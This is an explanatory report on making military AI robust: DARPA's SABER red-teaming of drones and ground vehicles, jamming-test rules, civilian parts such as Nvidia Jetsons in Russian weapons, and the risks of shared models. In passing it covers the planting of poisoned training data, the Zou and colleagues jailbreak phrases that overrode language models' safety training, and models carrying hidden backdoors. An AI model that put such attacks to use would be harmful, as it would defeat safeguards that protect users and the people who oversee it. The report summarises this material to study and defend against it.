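| | Ground vehicle | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Drive itself across country to a goal | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission without direct human control |
| Sensors | Cameras, thermal, GPS, laser scanner, radar | Camera, possibly thermal |
| Measure of success | Average speed | Share of missions completed |
| Goal of the red team | Slow it down | Make missions fail |

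The drone is the more revealing choice because its makers gave it autonomy so that it could keep operating when its communications link was jammed, and the red team attacks the perception that this autonomy depends on.

Each target gets nine months, with trials of at least a week at the end of months one, three, six and nine. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) adds that the red team will have to deal with several sensors at once and will work with different amounts of knowledge, from full access to the model to almost none. Varying the red team's knowledge should help show how useful a captured drone would be to an enemy.

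The red team's score is

R = 1 / (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

P is the target's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, each scaled between 0 and 1. The three weights θ add to 1. A lower P, T or C raises the score. DARPA hopes the score will rise 40% by the last trial.

Suppose the weights are equal, T and C are both 0.9, and an attack slows the vehicle from 5 metres per second to 3. P is then 0.6 and R is 1.25. The team could reach the 40% goal, a score of 1.75, by cutting T and C to about 0.56 without slowing the vehicle any further. Cheaper and faster attacks do make an enemy more dangerous, but readers need to see P separately to know how badly the vehicle fails.

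SABER's design is also one-sided because the red team learns from each trial, but the programme does not include improving the defences. The teams that supply the vehicle and drone will hear what went wrong, and in a war they would be repairing the weakness between attacks. SABER's results should therefore show what a first encounter might look like, but be less informative about later ones.

No results appear to be public. The plan runs for 24 months, so even if work began right after Bastian's presentation, it would not finish until March 2027. The public may not learn much then either, because participants in the trials need a secret clearance and DARPA must approve any publication. Meanwhile, Russia's striped trucks have brought something like an attack on AI into a real war, though their effect is unknown. DARPA's statement still holds for adversarial patterns in the strict sense.

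### Where a company may switch on a jammer

Testing a system against ordinary jamming requires a suitable site but no new science. In free space, a 10-watt jammer can reach GPS receivers up to 100 kilometres away, covering an area about the size of Belgium. A company that jams GPS to test its drone could disrupt airliners, ambulances and mobile networks that depend on GPS for timing. In the United States, it would also be breaking the law unless it had permission.

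Engineers can contain the interference during tests by feeding it into the receiver through a cable or by working in a shielded room. These methods test the electronics well, but they don't show how the antenna behaves when a drone banks, how hills block the signal, or what the pilot does when the video breaks up.

In July 2026 the FCC eased part of the restriction on jamming. A company with an experimental licence may now jam a drone's control link if it operates both the jammer and the drone, does so to test equipment for federal, state or local authorities, and causes no harmful interference to anyone else. The same applies to tests of whether a drone can resist jamming. The FCC reasoned that interference means unwanted energy, and energy that a company aims at its own receiver isn't unwanted. It also pointed to places with vacant frequencies, such as a block around Bennettsville, South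 Carolina. The ruling doesn't cover satellite navigation, and its reasoning would be hard to extend there because nobody controls all the GPS receivers within a jammer's range.

The FCC also gave state and local agencies nationwide 180-day permission to use drone jammers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026) reports that CTIA, the wireless industry's association, wants agencies to be required to notify, consult or get approval from affected licence holders before they deploy a jammer.

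The shortage of test sites leaves some drones poorly prepared for jamming. In June 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, invited five companies to a range in Alaska and tried to jam their drones and radios. *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (Albon, 2025) reports that for most of them it was the first flight outside a laboratory setting. Several struggled to hold a target or follow a route, partly because of the jamming and partly because the technology was less mature than expected. Some improved over the four days. The drones were part of Artemis, a project seeking cheap long-range models that could work through jamming and spoofing. In ArcticToday's *Jammed and confused*, DIU's Trent Emeneker says of American drones in general, "We are just really far behind."

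DIU then set up a task force, the Range Strike Group, to make such tests easier to hold. One of its early jobs was to list the approvals a test needs, since the Pentagon, the FAA and the FCC each have rules about interference with GPS or communications. The group could only recommend changes and find an office to carry them out. DIU also announced Project G.I., a prize competition for drones meant to work with disrupted communications, with live trials alongside military operators.

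The Army went further in August 2026 and opened several ranges to private companies. Military Times' *Army opens test ranges to private industry* (2026) lists Dugway in Utah, West Cibola in Arizona, Camp Shelby in Mississippi, Camp Grayling in Michigan and one range abroad. Companies don't need a government contract to apply, which removes an obstacle for small firms. The U.S. Army's *Army opens premier test ranges to private industry for rapid innovation* announced an event at Camp Grayling for the week of 13 September, with electronic warfare modelled on that in Ukraine. It isn't clear whether DIU's task force was involved.

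Even the armed forces lack enough space for live jamming. Tucker reports in *Special operators seek larger ranges for electronic warfare and drone development* that the Army's special warfare trainers have asked regulators for larger areas in which to jam mobile-phone and GPS signals. Norway partly solves this problem for civilian and military users by allowing live jamming and spoofing for a few days each year around a village on the remote island of Andøya, where companies test receivers, cars and drones. These tests can show that a receiver copes with known attacks, but not how it would fare against an opponent who adapts.

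## Which commercial components can be shared

An army that buys a commercial drone can decide separately whether to keep each part. A processor that calculates correctly in a warehouse robot will also do so over a battlefield, but a radio that stays on one frequency may fail the first time an enemy jams it.

| Layer | What can stay unchanged | What additions can protect | What the army has to replace |
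|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | The chip and its module | A shielded case and encrypted storage help | Boards that leave no room for filters |
| Camera | The image sensor | A laser filter or a second, thermal camera helps | Lenses that make the target too small |
| Navigation receiver | The chip that reads civilian signals | An anti-jam antenna or a map-matching camera helps | The whole receiver, if the drone needs encrypted military signals |
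| Radio | Mobile-network modems, in some places | A relay helps | Most control links near the front |
| Flight software | Code that keeps the drone level and on course | Checks that compare sensors help | Peacetime rules, such as landing when a signal disappears |
| Pretrained model | The design and general visual features | Further training helps, including on attacks | Models of unknown origin, where an error could kill |
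| Training data | Pictures of roads, trees and civilian vehicles | Edited pictures with new paint or weather help | Nothing, but the army must add its own pictures of enemy vehicles |

### From processor to training data

The processor is the easiest layer to share, because jamming and disguised trucks don't affect how it calculates. iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV* gives a price of $249 for the Jetson Orin, the civilian Nvidia computer in Russia's V2U drone. More powerful versions cost more.

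The V2U also has a Sony image sensor, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone*. Manufacturers mass-produce such sensors for phones and cars, so an army would gain little by designing its own.

Designers have more choice with navigation. The V2U has a single, unprotected GPS module, and Ukrainian intelligence thinks the drone navigates mainly by comparing camera images with stored terrain. The MS001, a version of the Iranian-designed Shahed, uses the same family of computer, but TechSpot reports that it also has a jam-resistant antenna and a thermal camera. The V2U's method weighs less and is probably cheaper than protecting the receiver, but it needs light and distinctive ground.

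Most commercial radios need replacing near the front, but the mobile-network modem in some V2U drones was an exception. It used a SIM card from a Ukrainian provider, so an operator could control the drone through Ukraine's phone network. Ukraine couldn't jam that link without cutting off its own phones nearby, but the provider could look for the card and block it.

Most flight software can be shared, because keeping a quadcopter level is the same task in civilian and military use, but the restrictions built in for peacetime are a problem in war. For years, civilian drones from the Chinese manufacturer DJI broadcast the operator's position and would not take off in restricted areas. Russian developers distribute modified software, called 1001, that removes such limits. In July 2025 they said hackers had broken into the servers that distribute it, and they told units to disconnect the terminals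 used to install it.

Civilian training data also meets only some military needs. COCO, a public dataset that developers often use to pretrain detection models, has labels for trucks, boats and aeroplanes but none for tanks. Adding labels is quick, since one person drawing a box every ten seconds can finish 20,000 in about 56 hours. Getting the pictures is harder, because the army has to film enemy vehicles from the same height and angle as its drones' cameras.

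An added part can lower the cost of each hit even though it makes the drone more expensive. An ordinary FPV drone costs about $350, so if it hits 15% of the time, each hit costs about $2,300 in drones. The Fourth Law's guidance module adds at most $100. If it raises the hit rate to 70%, the low end of CSIS's estimate, the cost per hit falls to about $640. That estimate comes from interviews, but the module would break even at a hit rate of just over 19%.

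### How the Jetson reaches Russian weapons

Nvidia stopped selling directly to Russia in March 2022. For *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*, the lawyer Mitch Jackson (2026) searched Ukraine's public database of foreign parts in Russian weapons after its update of 13 November 2026. Of its 6,377 records, Jackson counted nine with Nvidia as the manufacturer. These nine cover several reconnaissance and attack drones, including the Lancet, the V2U and the Geran-2, as well as the S-71M cruise missile. The number of records is a poor guide to the number of parts, since one record could stand for a single wreck or for a part in thousands of drones.

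*Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile* (Levytska, 2026) quotes Ukrainian intelligence as saying that the module "may indicate" that Russia is using AI in the cruise missile. A computer in the wreckage doesn't show what the missile used it for.

In 2025 an Nvidia spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that the company sells Jetson Orin modules to students, developers and startups, that they are "not designed for military purposes", and that they aren't available in Russia. Nvidia promised to cut off any distributor that broke US export controls. When the cruise missile turned up in August 2026, the company said that used Jetsons are "available through many reseller channels" (OODA Loop, *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile*). The module in the missile came out in 2023, so it can't be stock that Nvidia sold to Russia before leaving the country.

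Some modules also pass through legitimate manufacturers. The V2U's Jetson sits in a small computer made by Leetop, a Chinese company, and DroneXL (2025) quotes Ukrainian intelligence as saying that most of the drone's other parts come from China too. This doesn't show who sold the modules to Russia. Nvidia can cut off a distributor only if it can identify it, and a used module may have had several owners.

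The quantities are also small enough to hide. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in one month. Fitting each one with a $249 module would cost about $550,000, and all the modules would fit in a few suitcases.

American export policy has mostly focused on much larger chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a November rule aimed at sales to data centres, which has little bearing on a used robotics kit. *U.S. Weighs New Export Controls on Nvidia’s Jetson Robotics Chips* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that officials were also considering controls on the Jetson at the end of that month, but hadn't decided which models to include. *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Nvidia was also tightening its own restrictions on foreign sales.

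Controls can still make the modules scarcer and more expensive. If smuggling tripled the price, each drone would cost about $500 more. That is more than the price of an ordinary FPV drone but very little compared with the cost of a cruise missile. Tighter controls might therefore keep the Jetson out of some of the cheapest weapons while barely affecting the most destructive ones. Russia could also switch to Chinese processors, which can probably run the small models these drones use.

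### What Skydio changed

Western companies have had the opposite problem. Their drones had good computers but couldn't cope with jamming. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2024 that Ukrainian officials found small American drones fragile and unable to overcome Russian jamming. Some couldn't complete their missions or return home. Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, acknowledged that its X2 had not done well at the front.

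Skydio's staff repeatedly visited Ukraine while developing a successor, the X10D. The X10D replaced the fixed-frequency radio with one that changes channels when it detects jamming, and its improved camera navigation lets it fly higher without GPS. Its processor is a Jetson Orin, from the same civilian family as the V2U's.

The newspaper reported that Ukraine had asked for thousands of the new Skydio drones. The request suggests that the changes helped, but it doesn't show how many of the drones survive.

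### A copy to practise on

An army can use the same processor as its enemy with little harm, but using a widely available recognition model is riskier because the enemy can download it and practise attacks on it before capturing a drone. Further training on military images changes the model, but attacks designed on the public version may still work on the army's version.

A shared model also lets one successful attack affect every user. Suppose an army has ten types of drone, and each month the enemy has a 10% chance of finding a paint scheme that defeats a given model. If all ten types use the same model, there is a 10% chance each month that they all fail. If each has its own model and the enemy's searches are independent, an average of one type still fails each month, but the chance that all ten fail in the same month is one in ten billion.

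Real models fall somewhere in between. Xing and colleagues' radar tests showed that attacks transfer between models, but less well when the designs are very different. Using three or four different designs would therefore give more protection than training ten copies of the same one.

Separate models also take more work to maintain, because each must be retrained and tested whenever the enemy changes its paint. An army with a small team might end up with ten outdated models instead of one current model. A reasonable compromise would be to use one model for most drones and keep a second, with a different design, ready to replace it.

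### The case against commercial foundation models

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that commercial foundation models give an enemy more ways to attack military systems. Foundation models are general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, that developers can adapt to many tasks. The paper focuses mainly on intelligence and targeting, and mentions a contractor that advertised a system for writing targeting reports from public sources.

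Their argument begins with the supply chain. Companies train these models on huge amounts of web data, where an attacker can plant poisoned examples. Many people also label data or rate the model's answers, and any of them could introduce a fault, deliberately or not. Developers of military and safety-critical systems normally document where every part came from, a practice called traceability. A buyer can't do that for a model if its maker doesn't disclose the data or the people involved.

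Khlaaf and colleagues argue that later training can't fix the problem. They write that researchers can always construct attacks that transfer across all existing foundation models, so an enemy could bypass protections an army adds. Keeping the model secret doesn't solve this, because attackers can extract training data and some information about the model from its answers alone.

They conclude that armed forces may have to keep their AI separate from commercial foundation models. But they don't present military-only models as a complete solution, since these would also make mistakes and reveal information through their answers.

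The training data of a model trained on much of the web is hard to trace. This is less of a problem for a small recognition model on a drone, because a developer can check 20,000 training images by hand, though not the pretrained model underneath. Attacks designed on one model do not work equally well on others. In 2023 Zou and colleagues designed phrases that overrode the safety training of open language models. The same phrases worked on the commercial model GPT-3.5 in 87.9% of cases, but on Claude 2, also commercial, in only 2.1%. Such transfer is still a serious weakness, but an army has reason to compare models instead of treating them all as equally exposed.

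### Do more users make a model safer?

The main argument for commercial models is that wide use exposes flaws sooner and lowers each user's share of the cost of fixing them. A $1 million update costs $1 per user when a million users share it, but $1,000 per drone for an army that has 1,000 drones and pays for the update alone.

Experience with ordinary software partly supports the case for sharing components. In 2014 researchers found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, an encryption library that a large share of websites used. Despite that wide use, the flaw had gone unnoticed for about two years. But once the developers knew about it, they released a fix that everyone could install.

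Models are harder to repair than conventional software, because a programmer can't remove a weakness to a certain pattern by correcting a line of code. Retraining may also introduce new errors. Users find only the flaws they encounter, so millions of people who ask a model to describe their holiday photographs won't discover that it misses a striped truck from 300 metres up.

Wide use is most helpful for finding flaws in the layers that civilians and soldiers use in the same way, such as operating systems, encryption libraries and the code that runs a model on a chip. An army has to find for itself most of the flaws in a model that recognises disguised vehicles.

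### Chinese models in American products

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on Chinese open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download. The report covers civilian companies such as Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, an article for The Record, Smalley (2026) writes that companies choose these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise.

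In the foreword to House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairs compare the models with telephone equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. American carriers kept buying it after a warning in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it and equipment from another Chinese company, ZTE. The chairs make a similar comparison with DJI drones, which were already common in American police forces and industry when the government restricted new foreign drone models and components in December 2025.

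The chairs argue that a model is harder to remove than a radio because someone can download it, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without saying where it came from. They also warn that Chinese models, like models with a backdoor, may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests don't detect.

One of the report's 12 recommendations is to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, which would affect many military suppliers. Another is a bill of materials for AI, which would list a product's models much as a software bill of materials lists its libraries. A ban would be hard to enforce without that list. The report also recommends an American programme for open-weight models.

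Excluding Chinese models would reduce the risk that an opponent planted a fault in advance. It wouldn't stop the opponent from practising attacks, because an American open-weight model is just as easy to download. The army would still need its own training data and attack tests for a recognition model on a drone.

### Horowitz's argument about copying

Horowitz's remark that military AI may need extra hardening is part of an argument about how quickly countries can copy one another. If hardening makes a military system more difficult to build from civilian parts, the first country to build one may keep its lead longer.

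Horowitz starts from his theory of how earlier military inventions spread. It predicts that a technology spreads slowly if it is expensive, if only armed forces have a use for it, or if an army must reorganise to use it well. Railways spread quickly in the 19th century because companies wanted to move goods, while stealth aircraft spread slowly because they are complicated, expensive and of no use to airlines.

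He then describes two possible futures for military AI. In the first, the military relies on commercial technology. Companies in many countries develop similar products and publish some of their tools, and a finished program needs far less computing power to run than to train. Rivals therefore catch up quickly, so countries may compete by building more systems instead of better ones.

In the second, the most important military uses have no close civilian equivalent. An example is software that coordinates a whole battle faster than any person could. Rivals would then have to steal the technology or work it out from what they can observe. Horowitz also considers uses with a civilian equivalent, such as image recognition. A rival could buy an image recogniser but would still have to harden it against electronic warfare, hacking and spoofing, and make it work with its other equipment. Early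 adopters might therefore keep an advantage, mainly over countries without the money or skill to do the same.

Horowitz considers both futures plausible, but he expects even AI meant for military use to be easier to copy than stealth technology. He also thinks organisation often matters more than equipment. In 1940 Germany, France and Britain all had tanks, aircraft and radios, but Germany used them together far more effectively.

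### Copying in wartime

Small drones in Ukraine fit the first future better. Russia and Ukraine both used cheap civilian cameras and computers to build guidance that works under jamming. The need for hardening didn't stop either side, partly because they could buy that too. For example, the Geran's first sixteen-element antennas came from Chinese suppliers.

Designers also avoided some of the hardest problems. A drone that can track its target by itself doesn't need an unjammable radio for the last few hundred metres, and one that navigates by matching the ground to a map doesn't need an encrypted satellite signal. A rival can therefore reproduce a weapon's capabilities with different technology.

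Commercial models have also become easier to copy. In a joint advisory, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse six Chinese companies of training their models on answers from American ones, collected over millions of exchanges. They say this considerably shortened development and reduced its cost. The method needs access to a model's answers, so it would work less well against a military model that outsiders can't query.

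M-code, the encrypted military GPS signal, is a better example of Horowitz's second future. A rival can't copy it by buying parts, because it depends on secret keys and American satellites. But special hardening can slow the country that invents it as well as its rivals, and the US armed forces are still waiting for most of their M-code receivers.

The war in Ukraine is an unusual test because both sides are under extreme pressure, have many skilled engineers and constantly capture each other's equipment. A country at peace might take much longer to adapt the same parts. Some of the copies are also less well protected than a careful army would want. For example, the computer that Ukrainian experts recovered in Zaporizhzhia wasn't encrypted.

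Hardening therefore seems to protect a lead only where it depends on something a rival can't buy or work around, such as a secret key, a satellite network or recordings of the enemy's latest camouflage. The recordings go out of date, so an army that relies on them keeps its lead only by collecting new ones faster than its rival. This agrees with Horowitz's point about organisation more than with his point about hardening.

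### What civilian technology still lacks

Even parts that engineers can adapt quickly may lack evidence that they work against an enemy. Sofia and colleagues looked for what was missing in several civilian technologies, using technology readiness levels, a scale NASA devised that runs from 1 (a basic idea) to 9 (a system proven in use).

| Technology | Readiness in civilian use | What is missing for military use |
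|---|---|---|
| Automatic search for failures in simulation | 5–6 | Tests with jamming, spoofing and blinded sensors |
| Networks that cope with broken links | 6–7 | Proof that they can change between ways of working while jammed |
| Low-power chips that learn on board | 5–6 | Tests with deliberately altered sensor data |
| Safety evidence that keeps up with updates | 5–6 | A full demonstration that a certifying authority accepts |

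The ratings apply to civilian conditions, so a technology rated 6 in the table may not be at level 6 for a drone under attack. The researchers work for fortiss, which developed several of these tools and offers itself as a partner to armed forces, so they have an interest in presenting the remaining work as manageable.

A civilian testing method might transfer to military AI. OpenSBT, a free program, searches for traffic situations in which automatic emergency braking fails. It simulates many situations, scores each by how close the car comes to a collision, and makes new variations of the most dangerous ones. Sofia and colleagues suggest keeping the search and changing the score. For a drone, the program could look for the jamming or spoofing that does the most harm to its navigation.

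This would be much cheaper than losing drones in field trials, but the program can only vary what its designers included in the simulation. RAND's patches worked almost perfectly in digital tests but failed in the desert, and a defence that works in simulation could also fail in the field.

The networks have a more basic gap. One civilian method delivers each message by a fixed deadline while the network is intact. Another, which NASA uses with spacecraft, stores messages and passes them on whenever a link becomes available. A jammed drone unit would need to switch from the first method to the second and back without losing track of which messages are still useful. Sofia and colleagues write that neither civilian nor military research has solved this problem.

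### Should civilian products get military protection?

Sofia and colleagues also expect military work to benefit civilians. Attacks on electricity and water networks increasingly resemble those on military command systems, and rescue teams need drones and radios that work after a disaster has destroyed the phone network.

Some protections cost little and would suit almost any product, such as signed updates, encrypted storage and software that compares a satellite position with other sensors. Whether others are worth adding depends on their price. Suppose, using invented figures, that an anti-spoofing receiver adds $200 to a delivery drone worth $5,000. Without counting injuries to people below, the receiver pays for itself if it saves at least one drone in every 25 over their working lives. A company might therefore buy it for flights over the Baltic but not for a region with little spoofing.

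Other military features would make civilian products worse. A device that erases its keys when somebody opens the case is hard to repair. A drone that transmits nothing is hard for an enemy to find, but it is also hard for air traffic controllers and other aircraft to detect.

The public also has an interest in police being able to stop civilian drones. Police use jammers against drones near stadiums and prisons, and the FCC has just made that easier in the United States. If every commercial drone could resist jamming, police would lose one of their gentler ways to stop them. Armies would also face drones that are harder to jam, since their enemies buy commercial drones too. The United States accepted a similar risk when it relaxed its export rules on anti-jam antennas.

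One way to reduce this conflict is to protect a civilian drone's ability to land safely but not its ability to finish the trip. A delivery drone that detects spoofing could use its camera to find clear ground and land there. That would protect people below and usually save the drone, but it would be of little use to an army that wants the drone to reach its target.
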